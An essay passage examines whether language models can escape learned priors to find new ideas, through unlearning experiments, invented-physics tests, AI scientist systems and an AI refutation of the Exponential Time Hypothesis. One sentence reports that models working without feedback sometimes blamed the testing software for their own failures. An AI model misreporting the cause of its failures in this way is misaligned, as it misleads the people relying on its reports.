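Most of these experiments compare papers from before and after a single date, but the papers also differ in many other ways. Researchers can make a better comparison by giving the same sentence to a series of models with closely spaced cutoffs. Economists have built such series to test financial predictions with models that were not trained on the outcomes.

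The models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) have cutoffs from 1999 onward and follow instructions, with some loss of performance. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Malamud, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) provides monthly versions from 2013 to 2024. Its largest models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens of dated web text, about twelve times as much text as the historical model Ranke-4B was trained on. They come close to ordinary models of similar size on tests of common sense and language.

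The dates are also more reliable than those of scanned books. A copy of a web page saved in March 2016 can't contain anything written later. This removes most of the leakage from misdated books and modern editors' additions.

In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated that Covid-19 was not airborne, but it later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. A researcher could take two matched statements, one saying that Covid-19 is airborne and one saying that it is not, and measure the penalty on the first with each monthly model. After subtracting the part due to wording, as proposed for continental drift, the researcher could compare the change in the penalty over time with the dates of the main studies and official announcements. A drop soon after the studies appeared would suggest that the model had learned from the evidence, while a drop only after the announcements would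 suggest that it had mostly learned from authority.

Nothing between 2013 and 2024 overturned a science as completely as plate tectonics did, but those years include many smaller reversals and many bold claims that failed. With a model for each month, researchers could collect far more than the 20 pairs of successful and failed theories that a convincing test would need. Web pages are, however, a poor substitute for the technical literature.

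## Modern models asked to go against what they have read

A historical language model such as GPT-1900 lacks later knowledge, but it is so weak that its failures are hard to interpret. Modern models are more capable, but their training data already contains the answers. Researchers have tried to get around this by removing a single result from a modern model to see whether the model rediscovers it, or by describing a world whose laws appear in no textbook.

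### Removing one result

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a known result from a model through unlearning, which is extra training that makes a model lose a particular piece of knowledge. Developers mostly use unlearning for private data, copyrighted text and dangerous instructions. In Yang's test, the researcher picks a theorem or algorithm and removes it along with its "forget-closure", which consists of its paraphrases, the intermediate steps that lead to it, and longer chains of reasoning from which the model could reconstruct it. The model then has to derive the result from basic axioms and tools.

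Unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it, so Yang would check whether any remains by rephrasing questions about the result, looking for traces in the model's internal activity, and trying to restore the knowledge with a little retraining. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Yang recommends starting with mathematics and algorithms, where software can check the answers.

With a scientific theory, it would be difficult to decide how much to remove. Lorentz's equations and Poincaré's lecture lead toward special relativity. A model that kept them would already have most of the theory, but removing them would make its task harder than Einstein's.

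### Reinventing twenty algorithms

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on 20 famous algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They used three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and trained a separate copy to forget each algorithm. The training started with examples of refusals, then rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm, with another language model as the judge. Afterward, 90 to 96% of the copies' answers to test questions, depending on the model, revealed nothing.

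Each copy then had to solve programming problems that required the missing algorithm, within a time limit suited to that algorithm's speed. It could run its code and, after a failure, try again with feedback from the same model acting as a checker. Each algorithm had 128 trials at each of three hint levels: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step explanation in words.

| Model | Success with no hint | With a general hint | With step-by-step hints | Algorithms found at least once with no hint |
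|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30% | 39% | 73% | 10 of 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7% | 13% | 47% | 6 of 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35% | 41% | 73% | 11 of 20 |

For nine of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded without hints. One of the nine makes a single pass through a list to find the item that makes up more than half of it. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never found this algorithm, even with the general hint, but succeeded every time with the step-by-step explanation, so it could write the program and lacked only the idea. The task also specified how fast the method had to be, which left no reason to rate a fast method as improbable. This is a fairly pure case of a system never producing an idea, as opposed to rating it too low.

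The successes are harder to interpret, because the copies may not have forgotten everything. Zhao and colleagues trained them only on questions about the algorithms, not on programming tasks, to avoid damaging their ability to program. A copy could therefore have learned not to discuss an algorithm while still being able to write it. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers to test questions contained nothing about Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, but the model then produced a working solution in 96% of trials. The algorithm is short enough that the model could have reinvented it, but leftover memory would produce the same result.

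Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent. The limit is approximate because unlearning can also damage a model's other abilities. The copy of Gemma that had unlearned a text-compression method scored 46% on a mathematics competition, down from 82%, so its failure to find the method again may have had little to do with the missing idea. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also never found the method without step-by-step hints, though it always did with them. Damage can't explain that failure, because the model's mathematics score fell by only two points.

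In another experiment the researchers blocked the models from writing the algorithm's name without removing anything from them. Success rates still fell by an average of 23 percentage points across four models, two of which had about 30 billion parameters. A model can evidently contain an idea but fail to use it when it is prevented from naming it.

In this experiment, persistence made the models more reliable at finding ideas already within their reach but brought no new ones. Shalyt and colleagues want AI that can stay obsessed with an idea for years, but without the checker's feedback, the models wrote less after each failure and sometimes attributed the failure to the testing software. Feedback raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, and feedback from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%, but the number of algorithms it found stayed at ten.

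All these models are small by current standards. The three unlearned models never found Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices without step-by-step hints. But OpenAI's AI had produced a much faster method than Strassen's by October 2026, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

### Worlds with different laws

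A model can't have memorized laws that a researcher has just made up. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Dong Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three settings. In one, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so an object stops as soon as nothing pushes it. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics. The third, Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics at once.

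The test has four stages, each in a new session that receives only the text of earlier answers. The model reads 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of what happens in the world and infers rules from them. It then makes the rules precise, uses them to predict amounts in new situations, and reviews its own work for errors. Two language models judge each stage, and a person decides when they disagree widely. A run passes only if the first three stages all succeed.

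Six of 15 runs passed in the force-and-velocity world, six of 15 in Aristotle's, and none of 15 in Decay World. The zero doesn't mean that the models understood nothing, because a run had to pass three stages in a row. A model with an even chance at each stage would pass one run in eight, and would fail all 15 about 13% of the time.

The models almost never predicted the wrong direction of change in Decay World, but they often got the amount wrong because they switched back to ordinary physics formulas mid-calculation. For example, if a lamp's brightness in an invented world is inversely proportional to distance, moving it three times as far away should leave a third of the brightness, but the familiar inverse-square law gives a ninth. A model that wrote down the new rule correctly and then calculated a ninth would still be right that the light gets dimmer.

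In a Bayesian system, this mistake would produce a wrong Bayes factor. If someone measured a third of the brightness, the odds should shift strongly toward the new theory. But a system that had calculated a ninth under both theories would assign the measurement the same low probability under each, and the odds would not change. An ordinary program that applies the written rule could do the calculation instead. Asking the model to check itself seems less promising, since in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an error, its review reported none.

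Aristotle's mechanics is a slightly different test, because the models have read about it mostly as a mistake. They passed as often in Aristotle's world as in the force-and-velocity world, which is weak evidence that a theory's bad reputation does not stop a model from reasoning within it. With only 15 runs in each world, the experiment could easily have missed a large difference.

In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA let its system, Albert, choose its own experiments, whereas Zhang chose the observations in advance. Albert runs for up to 24 hours, using separate AI agents to propose hypotheses, pick one to test and operate simulated instruments. ARIA put it in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth.

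With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in a world of causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found two of the chemistry rules and all of the causal ones. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither model found more than three of the five. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months. They show that models can produce unfamiliar rules, but they don't measure how many false ones the models also proposed, because ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not subtract points for wrong rules. ARIA also doesn't report whether the models missed rules because they assumed familiar science, so of the two experiments only Zhang's gives direct evidence of that.

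Both experiments are easier than a scientific revolution in one respect, because no literature about the invented worlds defends a rival theory. In ARIA's worlds, experiments are also easy to run, so a model needs only a few more of them to overcome a low prior on a strange rule.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI overturned an assumption that researchers had relied on for decades. The assumption concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The goal is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

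With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. Shortcuts exist, but the best one known in August 2026 still took time proportional to about 1.307ⁿ, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record. That is about 2^(0.386n), so the time doubles with every 2.6 extra switches. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, says that growth of this kind is unavoidable:

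there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn)

Better algorithms could reduce the 0.386, but never below c.

OpenAI announced on October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false. Its AI had found an algorithm for which the exponent is at most a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

The factor after n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base two, it is 1 for 2¹⁶ switches, a half for 2²⁵⁶, and a sixteenth for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every setting on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

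According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model produced the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input and 14 million tokens of output, roughly the length of a hundred books. Such an algorithm would refute the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^o(n) time.

Many theorems show that other problems are hard if ETH is true. As Fortnow stresses in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), these problems may still be hard, but the theorems no longer give a reason to think so. The new algorithm does not provide a faster way to solve the traveling salesman problem, for example. A language model that had learned the conclusions of such theorems without the condition that ETH is true would now be overconfident about all of them.

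### What the literature believed

A few days after the announcement, Gasarch published a two-year-old note that called ETH "widely believed" (reprinted in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, 2026). The main reason given was that many people had tried and failed to find a much faster algorithm. Gasarch had a better reason to believe a weaker claim, P ≠ NP, which says that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would quickly solve every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, which seems too good to be true. Gasarch wanted a similar argument for ETH but doubted that one existed.

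Other specialists wrote similarly. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, told students that exponential difficulty seemed a reasonable conjecture after the best algorithms had barely improved on brute force in 50 years. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, warned against too much skepticism about unproved conjectures and agreed with a colleague that other sciences would already have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature. Fortnow (2016), in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, wrote more cautiously that such assumptions were not certain but that nobody was likely to disprove them soon.

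The failed attempts were weaker evidence for ETH than they seemed. They made it probable that nobody would find a fast algorithm for puzzles of practical size, and the refutation has not changed that. But ETH concerns what happens as n grows without limit, and experience with real puzzles could not have revealed an algorithm that helps only on inputs too large for any computer.

Ryan Williams published a list of estimated likelihoods, which Fortnow discussed in *NP is Hard* (Computational Complexity, 2018). Williams gave a 20% chance that P = NP, which Fortnow thought was nearly 20 percentage points too high. Because ETH implies P ≠ NP, Williams could not consistently give ETH more than 80%, so his penalty on ETH being false should have been two bits at most. Fortnow's could have been far larger, although both had read much the same literature. In a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, Williams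 cautioned that the numbers were not rigorous and that their order mattered more.

Nobody appears to have published any probability that a language model gave ETH before October 2026. Researchers could still measure it, because models with earlier training cutoffs remain available. They could also ask those models about the 372 major open problems that, by Fortnow's count, OpenAI's AI had solved in an earlier release that month. The models could not have read the answers, and 372 problems would be enough to test calibration.

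Such a test would need to account for which problems AI can solve. Refuting ETH took one algorithm, but proving it would have required showing that no such algorithm exists. That would also have settled P versus NP, which nobody knows how to do. Suppose a field has 20 such assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true, and four turn out to be false. If researchers can settle only the false ones, they will refute every assumption they settle, even though the 80% estimate was right.

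This is close to what happened. Anthropic's AI also refuted two similar assumptions, about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and about finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. For the list problem, it reduced the exponent of the running time from 2 to 1.9992, which would save less than 2% on a billion numbers if nothing else changed. OpenAI's AI proved a fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, with a single construction. Gasarch had believed all four and, by his count, was right about one. That record is only weak evidence that the experts were overconfident.

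### Search and checkable proof

Nobody had to decide that ETH was probably false before it was refuted. OpenAI gave its AI a large collection of open problems, and Fortnow reports that the AI solved fewer than 10% of them. In such a broad search, a low prior does harm only if it makes someone leave a problem out. Felin and Holweg argue that new knowledge needs people whose beliefs go beyond the evidence, but for problems like this one, enough attempts can replace such beliefs.

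The literature that assumed ETH also contained material for refuting it. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works, including some on subjects as distant as octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. One is the 2024 paper *The asymptotic rank conjecture and the set cover conjecture are not both true*, so specialists already knew that two of their conjectures conflicted. Within days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs.

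The possibility that ETH is false was not an unconceived theory either, since every theorem that begins "if ETH is true" implies that possibility. Zhang notes that in AI's greatest successes so far, people have supplied a precisely stated problem and a way to recognize a solution. The scientists who developed relativity and germ theory were given neither. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that P versus NP will require new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs at all within five years.

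Once the AI had a proof, accepting it did not depend on anyone's prior. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI asked Williams to lead an outside review, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. Although Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, as 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a program could still check it. People still had to confirm that the formal statement expressed the intended claim. Szeider found that it did, for a slightly weaker bound that also refutes ETH.

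Even a very skeptical reader would soon have had to accept the refutation. Suppose someone put the odds against a refutation at 1,000 to one and gave a false result a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing such a check. Passing the check would then provide about 13 bits of evidence and shift the odds to ten to one in favor. Anthropic's separate proof would raise them further. Continental drift took half a century to overcome a gap of that size.

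Gasarch has already suggested replacing ETH with a much weaker claim, that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). The new algorithm comes nowhere near refuting this claim. The replacement keeps as much of the old belief as the evidence allows, as a Bayesian would recommend.

### Geology and medicine

A system could search for new ideas about the Earth or disease as broadly as it searches for proofs, but it would have no equivalent of Lean to check them. Suppose it proposes 1,000 unpopular medical treatments, one of which works. A clinical trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive when a treatment doesn't work. Each treatment that succeeds is tested again in another independent trial.

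| Successful trials | Working treatments left, on average | Useless treatments left, on average | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 80% |

Each success provides four bits of evidence, so three successes overcome the initial ten-bit penalty. But the first round takes 1,000 trials, which nobody would pay for. Someone has to choose perhaps ten treatments to test, and a prior learned from text could influence the choice. If the prior ranks the working treatment 400th, nobody will test it, so there will be no evidence about it. The limit on how much a low prior can worsen predictions doesn't help here, because it only covers predictions about observations that someone actually makes.

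Evidence in these fields can also be disputed in ways that a formal proof cannot. The trials in the table are independent, but real ones may share a flaw. If others had repeated Kaufmann's electron measurements with the same apparatus, for example, all the results might have had the same flaw. Geologists who doubted Wegener could say he had misidentified the rocks, and settling that meant traveling to South America.

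Some arguments in geology and medicine are mathematical, and software could check those, though this would not always have helped the right theory. Software would have confirmed Jeffreys's calculations about Wegener's forces, but it could not have tested the assumption that the mantle was too stiff to flow. OpenAI's October announcement also included a result about the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. Such a proof can show that a theory is mathematically sound, but experiments are still needed to show whether it describes nature.

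The closest thing to a checkable proof in the debate over continental drift was Vine and Matthews's prediction of magnetic stripes on the seafloor, which anyone could compare with the *Eltanin*'s measurements. An AI might have made the same prediction decades earlier by working out where the rival theories disagreed. But to test it, someone would still have had to send a ship with a sensitive enough instrument when most geologists thought the theory was wrong.
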